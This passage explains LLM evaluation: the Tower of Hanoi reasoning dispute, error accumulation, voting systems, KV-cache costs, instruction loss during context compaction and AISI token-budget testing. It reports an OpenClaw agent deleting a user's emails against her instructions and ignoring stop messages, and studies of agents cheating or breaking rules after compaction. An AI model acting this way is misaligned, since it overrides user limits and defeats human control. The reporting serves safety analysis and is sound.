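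A safety test of the model alone therefore doesn't establish what the same model can do with a code interpreter. The difference also matters for the containment theorem, which assumes a machine that can run any program it receives. A model with a fixed window doesn't meet that assumption on its own, because some programs need more memory than the window provides, but a model with a code interpreter comes much closer.

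## The Tower of Hanoi experiment: inability or an exhausted output limit?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models solved small puzzles but failed completely on larger versions of the same puzzles. Critics replied that some required answers were longer than the models were allowed to write, and that some puzzles had no solution. The Turing-completeness proofs can't explain why the models failed, because they show only that suitable weights exist, not that a particular model has them. Finding the reason takes arithmetic and further experiments.

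### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, $n$ disks of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player must move the other $n-1$ disks to the middle peg, move the largest to the third peg, and then move the $n-1$ disks again to put them on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves needed and adds one, so $n$ disks need $2^n - 1$ moves.

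| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks to the third peg | $2^n - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one empty square | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Roughly proportional to $n$ (11 for $n = 3$) |
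| Blocks World | Restack $n$ blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to $n$ |

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, along with a smaller version of R1. They also tested Claude and DeepSeek models that answered without a long chain of thought. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and none of the models had tools. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

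On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks but failed with nine.

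The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size where they began to fail. They then wrote less, although they were mostly far below the token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of "a fundamental scaling limitation" in how these models reason.

### How many disks fit into 64,000 tokens

The best-known reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write one move:

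| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list the moves once | Tokens to list them twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 655,340 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model can list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. The last column matters because the prompt told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. A model that did so and then repeated the list as its answer would run out of tokens at 12 disks.

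The number of tokens also depends on the wording and on how a model divides text into tokens. *Lost in Context* (2026) had models write each move as a sentence, which took about 13 tokens for most models and about 25 for Claude. The largest tower in that study had 12 disks, a size chosen to fit within the models' output limits. But at 25 tokens a move, the answer takes about 102,000 tokens. Both Claude models in the study had a limit of 64,000, so by these figures neither could have finished.

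In the Apple experiment, the output limit explains the failures with 13 or more disks, but not those with eight or nine. Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes from 13 up from their revised paper. The full list of moves for eight disks takes only 4% of the 64,000 tokens available, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the limit. The position of the first mistake is even stronger evidence that the limit didn't cause these failures. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten disks, it came around move 100 of 1,023, when the model had used only about 1,000 tokens on its list.

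Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early. He cites a replication in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Stopping early could explain some incomplete answers and perhaps part of the drop in reasoning, but not why a model that kept writing made an illegal move near the beginning.

### An impossible crossing and a program as the answer

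Lawsen also noticed that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people have no solution, yet the original experiment counted every attempt at them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The models still mostly failed from three pairs on. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but the first mistake came as early as move 4.

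Lawsen says the Blocks World prompt asked for the *shortest* solution, which is NP-hard to find in general, while the simulator accepted any valid one. So a model might have spent tokens on a harder problem than it needed to solve. But the Apple team always used the same regular pattern of blocks, so the general NP-hardness result doesn't show that these puzzles were hard. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves.

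Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. They did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he made too few attempts to give reliable percentages. The models evidently knew the method. However, the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so they may have remembered the program, and writing it doesn't require them to keep track of 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues object that writing a program doesn't test the ability they wanted to measure, carrying out a long series of steps without help. That ability is reasonable to measure, but failing at it doesn't show that a model has no method for solving the puzzle.

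They also gave the models a method for solving the puzzles, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the difficulty was in carrying out the moves. The test is much less informative for Checker Jumping, because the supplied method is a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model following it still has to find the solution.

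The Decoder reported that Lawsen meant his comment, most of which Claude Opus wrote, as a joke, and that it contained many mistakes. But his point about the impossible crossings and the arithmetic for 13 or more disks are both correct.

### Small errors over many moves

A model can fail on a long puzzle even if it knows the method and has plenty of tokens. If it gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $T$ moves right with probability $p^T$. At 99.9% accuracy per move, ten disks give

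$$0.999^{1{,}023} \approx 0.36$$

so the model solves the puzzle about 36% of the time. With 15 disks, the probability is $0.999^{32{,}767}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-15}$. To have an even chance with 20 disks, the model could make only about one mistake in 1.5 million moves.

A constant error rate also produces a sudden collapse, because each added disk doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that rate it would solve 43% of the puzzles with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. The chance that all 25 attempts with nine disks would fail is about 40%. So R1 could have failed at nine disks even if its accuracy per move was the same as with eight.

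*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation more directly. The models had to write only the first $c$ moves for a tower of ten disks, so the answer could get longer while the puzzle stayed the same. The disks had random labels so that the models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy again collapsed as $c$ grew, and the results fitted a formula for how small random errors accumulate.

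Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that random choice causes the failures. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a longer answer gives them more chances to pick a bad one. When the researchers made R1 always take its most probable token, it failed at eight disks instead of nine. This shows that random choice wasn't the main cause, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong and the risk of at least one error grows with the length of the answer.

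Accumulated errors don't explain every failure. If the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point whether the tower has 10 disks or 12. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12. River Crossing is an even clearer exception. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would complete the 11 moves needed for three pairs about 90% of the time, so the models that failed must have had trouble finding the right moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

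### More than a million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published in November 2025, describe a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, in 1,048,575 moves. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write a long chain of thought. MAKER relies on three methods:

- **One move per call.** Each call to the model receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which the software passes to the next call. No call has to read the earlier moves.
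- **Voting.** The software asks for the same move several times until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
- **Discarding suspicious answers.** The software throws away answers that have the wrong format or are longer than 750 tokens, and asks again. About 10% of the answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about one in a thousand of the shorter ones.

If the correct answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, the correct answer gets $k$ votes ahead first with probability

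$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, voting picks a wrong move only about once in a billion steps, so the whole run succeeds with a probability of about 99.9%. Without voting, the probability would be about $10^{-456}$.

This assumes that repeated attempts at the same move fail independently. In two runs on the same 10,000 positions, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same position wrong both times. A few positions were harder in the full run, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Strict format rules helped, because badly formatted answers were often wrong in the same way.

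With three votes for each move, the task takes at least 3.1 million calls. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. The required lead $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a million-step task costs about two thousand times as much as a 1,000-step task. Splitting the work into single moves is essential because two long lists of moves rarely match exactly. At 99.9% accuracy per move, voting on lists of 10,000 moves would cost roughly 22,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

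An ordinary program can print the same moves in about a second. The experiment is interesting because the model did every step itself and needed only to answer short questions reliably. But the prompt gave it the strategy, and software kept track of the position. This method would be much harder to use on a task that nobody knows how to divide into simple steps.

Meyerson and colleagues think this division could also make AI systems safer, because each call handles only a small part of the task and is easier to restrict and check. But it could make them less safe if every part of a harmful task looks harmless on its own, a risk Melo and colleagues warned about with agents. A safety test that gives a small model one attempt at a long task can underestimate what somebody could do with the same model and a few million calls.

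### When voting fails

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), who both list Apple among their affiliations, tested this approach in *LEAD* on newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both set to a low level of reasoning. They gave the models an explicit optimal strategy and asked for one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move, which is low enough for voting to work.

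In Checker Jumping, the models got most moves right almost every time but were wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes errors on those few moves more likely. If a model finds the correct move 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, waiting until one move leads by three votes lowers its chance of success from 40% to 23%. A larger puzzle can also be easier for a particular model. With voting, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 96% of its attempts with 16 checkers of each colour but in none with 15, because one or more of the moves with 15 were too hard for it.

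Pushkin and Abbé address this by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagree. Looking ahead may reveal that a bad move leads to trouble, and the software combines predictions made from neighbouring positions. With this method, GPT-5.2 succeeded in every attempt with 15 checkers of each colour and in 80% of attempts with 17, while o4-mini succeeded in 76% with 13. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so combining several models might also help.

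### What newer models do in a single answer

The 2025 scores describe models that their developers have since replaced. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, using nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy still fell sharply once puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

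They expected a model that really follows an algorithm to get worse gradually, and took a sudden collapse as a sign of pattern matching. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, the same $p^T$ as above, contradicts this. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of a correct solution falls from 77% with eight disks to 36% with ten and 2% with 12. A program running on slightly faulty hardware would collapse in the same way, so the shape of the curve can't show whether a model follows an algorithm.

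The drop in reasoning on hard puzzles doesn't seem to be common to all reasoning models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded on Blocks World problems and that its reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan. The model identified the blocks it had to move out of the way and dealt with them one by one. It is therefore more likely that the earlier models had learned to stop too soon than that they had reached a limit of their design.

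### How to find the cause of a failure

Before running a test, somebody should check that each puzzle has a solution and count how many tokens the shortest acceptable answer takes with each model's own tokens. The software should also record whether the model ended its answer itself or ran into the limit. After a failure, the tester can change one condition at a time:

| Change | Result | Likely cause of the original failure |
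|---|---|---|
| Raise the token limit | Answers that the limit had cut off are now complete and correct | Too few tokens |
| Ask for single moves from correct positions | Almost every move is right | Errors that add up, or trouble keeping track of the position |
| Ask for the same move many times | The model usually gives the same wrong answer | A particular step the model can't do |
| Ask for a program instead of a list | The program is correct | Length or execution, since the model can express a method |
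| Let the model run code | It solves the puzzle | Missing tools |

A model can fail for more than one reason at once. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move and a limit of 64,000 tokens can't finish a tower of 13 disks, but even without the limit it would solve that tower only about 0.03% of the time. Raising the limit alone would make it look as if the limit had never mattered. The tester would have to raise the limit and split up the task together to see the effect of both causes.

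If none of these changes helps, the model probably can't do the task in any of the ways tested. The token limit also has to increase enough to fit the next puzzle size tested. Doubling it from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens makes room for only one more disk, so a test that jumps from 12 disks to 15 would show no improvement. The UK AI Security Institute varies the limit over a much wider range in its safety tests.

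## Working memory: context windows, hardware and lost instructions

In the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, software kept track of the disks, so no call to the model had to read the earlier moves. Most AI agents instead keep the history of a task in the context window, including the user's instructions, the files they have read and their own earlier output. A longer history takes up more memory, slows the model and leaves room for fewer agents on each machine. When the history gets too long, the software has to drop part of it, which may include an instruction about what the agent must not do.

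### Weights and the key-value cache

A computer that runs a language model has to hold the weights in memory. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 chip has 180 gigabytes of memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so the weights alone need three chips.

The computer also stores a record of the text so far. In each layer, an attention head computes two lists of numbers for every token, a *key* and a *value*. To process a new token, the head compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens, which determines how much weight each one gets, and then averages their values using those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when the text gets longer, so the software keeps them instead of computing them again. This store is the *key-value cache*,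 and its size in bytes is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens}$$

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers and 64 attention heads. If every head stored its own keys and values, with 128 numbers in each list and one byte per number, each token would take

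$$2 \times 61 \times 64 \times 128 \times 1 = 999{,}424 \text{ bytes}$$

or about a megabyte. A million tokens would then need a terabyte, twice as much as the weights.

Designers have found ways to shrink the cache. In *grouped-query attention*, several heads share the same keys and values. Kimi K2.6 uses *multi-head latent attention*, which compresses the keys and values of all the heads in a layer into a single list of 576 numbers. In the formula, 576 replaces the factor 2 × 64 × 128, which reduces the cache to about 35 kilobytes per token. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's use of computing power, gives the same size, 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens.

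The table compares the three designs for a model of this shape. The last two columns show how many agents would fit on one Nvidia GB200 rack after the weights are loaded. The rack has 72 chips and 13.4 terabytes of memory.

| Design | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Cache for a million tokens | Agents with 100,000 tokens each | Agents with a million tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for all 64 heads | 100 GB | 1,000 GB | 129 | 12 |
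| Eight shared key-value heads | 12.5 GB | 125 GB | 1,032 | 103 |
| Compressed, as in Kimi K2.6 | 3.5 GB | 35 GB | 3,670 | 367 |

(The figures for a million tokens are hypothetical, because Kimi K2.6's window ends at about 262,000.)

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so reading is limited mainly by how fast the chips do arithmetic. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, which makes about $n^2/2$ pairs for a prompt of $n$ tokens. That is 5 billion pairs per head in each layer for 100,000 tokens, and 500 billion for a million. The rest of the work grows only in proportion to $n$, so attention takes a growing share of the total as prompts get longer.

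Epoch AI timed how long commercial models took to produce their first token. Adding 10,000 tokens to the prompt delayed the first token from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.14 seconds when the prompt was 100,000 tokens long and by 0.32 seconds when it was a million. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the delay was about 0.22 seconds at either length, though those measurements were noisier. Epoch infers that full attention accounts for much less of the computation in the Claude models.

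Writing is slower because each token needs its own forward pass, and for each pass the chip has to read the weights from memory again. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 50 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. An H100's *memory bandwidth*, the speed at which it can read its memory, is at most 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the weights takes 15 milliseconds per token. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens therefore takes about two and a half minutes. The arithmetic alone would take about two seconds, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

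Providers use this waiting time by serving many users at once. The chips read the weights once and use them to compute the next token for everyone. But each user has a different history, so the chips must read each user's cache separately. With Kimi K2.6 and 100,000 tokens per agent, the caches of 142 agents hold as much data as all the model's weights.

Bandwidth can therefore limit the number of agents before the memory is full. Epoch compared its calculations with 111 real test runs and found that the hardware achieved about 30% of its nominal bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Epoch assumes that the slowest speed users will accept is 35 tokens a second. At that speed, a GB200 rack can read about 4 terabytes per token. This is enough for the model's weights and the caches of roughly 1,000 agents with 100,000 tokens each, although the rack's memory has room for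 3,670. Providers can serve more agents at this speed with *speculative decoding*, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass.

### Supply and demand

Counting arithmetic operations therefore underestimates how much better new chips are at running agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis for Epoch, estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the estimate compares all the chips sold up to the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The same report describes a check with the newer model Kimi K3, in which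 one type of chip handled only about half the calculated load. Epoch expects growth to slow because one change of Nvidia chip generation gave an unusually large gain that the next won't match.

Li's analysis covers only supply. For demand, Epoch's best figures are from May 2026, when it estimated how many tokens a second the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write if they all ran Kimi K2.6:

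| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Making the input 16 times longer reduces the chips' output by a factor of 40. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much of it as staff at Apple or Meta reportedly do, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could easily supply that with short inputs but might not with long ones. Epoch found signs that demand was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, demand would more than double relative to supply every year, even if supply kept growing 4.6-fold a year. These figures are very uncertain, because the demand data mix large and small models and a better small model can replace a large one.

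A shortage would give providers a reason to keep contexts short, and some already do. GPT-5.6 models accept 1.05 million tokens, but Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shortens the history before it reaches 272,000. Above that length, OpenAI charges double for input.

### How much of the window a model can use

Models often overlook things in long texts, even when the text fits into the advertised window. A common test called MRCR uses a long conversation with several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% with a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for an earlier Claude model. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% at 128,000 tokens but only 26.3% at a million. *The Context Window*, an article in the AI Central newsletter that collects these scores, notes that nobody had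 independently verified Anthropic's. A later article in the newsletter, *The million token models*, gives 78.3% for Opus 4.6. Both companies have since released newer models, so the scores mainly show how much two models with similar advertised windows can differ.

Models also find a single passage more easily than they use a whole text. *Slipstream* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the context got longer, even though the relevant information was still there. Engineers call this *context rot*, and it is another reason agents shorten their history long before the window is full. A rule that is still in the window may therefore have less effect after 500,000 tokens of other material, so keeping the full history isn't a complete solution either.

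### Compaction, step by step

Most agents shorten their history by compaction, which typically works like this:

1. After each of the model's turns, the software counts the tokens in the context and compares the total with a set threshold.
2. Once the total reaches the threshold, the software asks the model to summarise its work so far.
3. It starts a new context with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and a request to continue.
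4. When the new context fills up, the model summarises again, working from the earlier summary and whatever has happened since.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that later calls to the model receive only the compacted context, so anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model. This illustrates in practice the theorem by Cui and colleagues that a system relying on summaries has only a constant amount of memory.

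Suppose a user asks an agent to go through an inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to delete anything without permission. After reading 3,000 messages, the agent might summarise its work as "Goal: clean up the inbox. Found 400 old newsletters. Next: deal with the rest." This summary is accurate and sufficient to continue the work, but it omits the instruction not to delete anything without permission. Later summaries can't restore that instruction, because the model writes them from a context that no longer contains it.

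In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how often summaries leave out instructions. In one of their tests, agents had to rebuild a program that they could run but whose code they could not see. They had three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out 1.93.

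The three rules were lost more slowly than they would have been if every summary had dropped each remaining rule with the same probability as the first summary did. At that constant rate, about 2.9 of them would have been gone by the tenth summary. The loss was probably slower because the models differed so much. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary and GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, but Claude Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51 and never lost all three.

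Task scores don't reveal the loss. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the software compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. An agent can reread its own files to find out what it has built, but the rules were nowhere except in the context. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, but what it dropped depended on the type of instruction:

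| Type of instruction | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The program-rebuilding test is weak evidence that agents break rules because they have lost them. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why they began, and an agent that is already cheating may be less likely to repeat the rule in its summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence. In 1,323 runs with seven models, agents never broke the rule while it was visible, but broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. That rate was 38% when the summary had dropped the rule and zero when the summary had kept it. If these percentages describe the same runs, about four in five summaries had dropped the rule.

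The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for strict safety norms. One likely reason is that models learn general norms in training and store them in the weights, which compaction doesn't change, but a company's rule about who must approve a payment may exist only in the context.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that an AI agent had started deleting her email against her instructions. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a user's computer and accounts. According to the posts that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction, during which, she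 wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction."

Her screenshots show that she sent messages at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. telling the agent to stop, but it kept issuing commands, one with a comment about getting all the remaining old messages to "nuke" them. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer running it. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it attempted to delete emails.

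Yue herself attributed the failure to compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when somebody suggested other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed some. She said she hadn't figured that part out yet. Compaction can't be the whole explanation, because she sent the stop messages after the agent had begun deleting. Either the software didn't pass them to the model in time or the model disregarded them, and either would be a separate fault from compaction.

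Weeks of successful use on the test inbox gave Yue little information about how the agent would handle the real one. A test that never fills the context enough to trigger compaction can't show what the agent does after compaction, no matter how many times someone runs it.

### What the remedies gain and cost

The cheapest remedy is to *pin* the rule, so the software copies it word for word into every new context instead of relying on the summary. In Chen's experiments, pinning brought violations from 30% back to zero and used about 47 tokens, though Chen also reports cases where it still fails. At Anthropic's price for cached input to Opus 5, $0.50 per million tokens, an agent that makes 500 calls would pay about one cent for those tokens. The difficulty is choosing what to pin. A developer can put known rules in the system prompt, but users also give instructions in the middle of a conversation,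 and a person or program has to recognise which of those should last.

The other remedies mostly help the agent finish its task, and the gains vary a lot between models. The scores out of 1 in the table are from PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of a research paper.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Save the full history to a file before compaction | Little change for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4; GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 | The agent has to find and reread what it needs |
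| Delete old outputs from tools, such as search results | 29% better in an internal Anthropic search test; no clear gain for Salle and colleagues | The agent may have to run the tool again |
| Compact later, at 260,000 tokens or more instead of 160,000 | GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 0.38 to about 0.60; Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed little | A larger cache and slower responses |

Having a smaller model write the summaries saves money but can lower scores. When Salle and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for this, GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43 on the same test, while Opus 4.6 did about as well as before.

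Files and retrieval systems, which fetch stored text in response to a model's query, work best when the model can specify what to look for. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment in which a GPT-5 agent that used compaction scored 70.5 on a test of finding information in documents but only 0.1 on a test where the answer depended on almost every line. If an agent's context no longer includes the rule that it needs permission to delete email, the agent has no reason to search its notes for that rule. External notes therefore protect an instruction only if the software makes the agent reread them.

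A longer window postpones compaction but makes each call more expensive. A request to Opus 5 with 1,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about 8 cents if the cache holds 100,000 tokens and 48 cents if it holds 900,000. These prices partly reflect the hardware. Artificial Analysis (2026) points out that cached tokens take up memory whether or not anyone uses them again, and OpenAI began to charge extra for writing to the cache with GPT-5.6.

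Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, another open model, reduce the computation needed for long contexts by using *linear attention* in three out of every four layers. These layers condense the text into a store of fixed size, so their work per token doesn't grow with the text's length. This cuts the part of the computation that grows with the square of the length to a quarter, but the store can't preserve every detail as the text gets longer. The remaining layers use full attention and still have access to every token.

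Epoch's timings may reflect the trade-off. With 850,000 tokens of input, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took 15.1 seconds to produce its first token, while GPT-6 Sol took 17.4. With 50,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol was slower, taking 2.3 seconds compared with 1.3 for GPT-6 Sol. The timings alone don't establish whether a change in attention caused either difference.

### Checking an agent whose run outlasts its window

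If an agent will run past its context window, a safety analysis has to establish where each rule is stored. Compaction doesn't affect the weights, and in Salle and colleagues' setup the system prompt also survives. A rule in the user's first message survives only if every summary repeats it. The analyst therefore needs to know at what context length the software compacts and how often it will do so in a typical run. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run with a threshold of 160,000 tokens.

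The tests have to include at least as many compactions as real use will, and the testers should read the summaries as well as watch what the agent does, because a rule missing from a summary is visible immediately. In Chen's runs, agents that had lost the rule still followed it 62% of the time. At that rate, the chance that three test runs would show no violation is $0.62^3$, or about 24%, even though the rule was missing in all three.

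The analyst also has to ask what happens if the model forgets everything the user told it. If the email software requires the user to confirm each deletion, messages can stay protected even when the agent loses the instruction. The restriction has to cover every route to the mailbox, because an agent that can run its own commands might bypass the email program. The user should also be able to stop the agent without relying on the model's memory. A stop button that ends the process works regardless of what is in the context, while a message asking the agent to stop works only if the model receives and obeys it.

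## Token budgets in capability tests: the UK AI Security Institute's measurements

When an agent fails a test, either it can't do the task or the testers stopped it too soon. Confusing the two led to an argument about puzzles in the case of the Tower of Hanoi, but in tests of whether a model can break into a computer network, it could lead a developer or a government to take too few precautions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has therefore measured how much its results change when it raises the token budget, often tenfold or more.

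The UK AI Security Institute plots each model's score against the token budget. If this *capability curve* is still rising at the highest budget tested, the score there is only a lower bound on what the model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that also tests AI models, considers a score at one fixed level of spending good enough for most purposes if scores reliably level off early, but less useful if they keep rising.

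### Seven benchmarks with higher limits

AISI's broadest study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It also included earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

The institute changed the usual setup in three ways. Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, or up to 50 million in one cybersecurity test and 100 million in the other. Compaction let the agent continue after its context passed 130,000 tokens. The agent could also submit up to 999 answers per run instead of one, but the software ended the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

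These budgets count input as well as output. An agent resends its context to the model at every turn, so it uses tokens much faster than it writes them. With a context of 100,000 tokens, a budget of 10 million lasts about 100 turns.

For the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the full budget with the score at the budget that published tests typically use:

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Average gain |
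|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

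The two large gains are uncertain. For FrontierMath the figure is 11.7 ± 11.0 points, and the study used only 12 of its problems.

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This figure differs from the table's because it is measured from 1 million tokens, while the table's is measured from the top of the usual range, where models have already made most of the gain.

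On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, even though the models could use over 600 times as many. This may be because the answers depend mainly on what a model already knows, but McFadyen and colleagues can't rule out that the automatic grader or their own setup lowered the scores. The setup also affected the curves for the other benchmarks. When agents got no feedback on their answers, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the agent kept repeating an answer, and hardly any ran out of tokens. Different software might have kept those agents searching for longer.

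Newer models solved more tasks than older ones on all six benchmarks where the researchers could compare individual tasks. The newer models were also more reliable on five of the six, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. Much of the progress was therefore on tasks that older models couldn't solve at all, and a test with a small token budget can miss it.

AISI says that newer models also gain more from each increase in the budget. The June data support this for FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the narrow cyber tasks, but only weakly or not at all for the other three. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

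### One long run or several attempts

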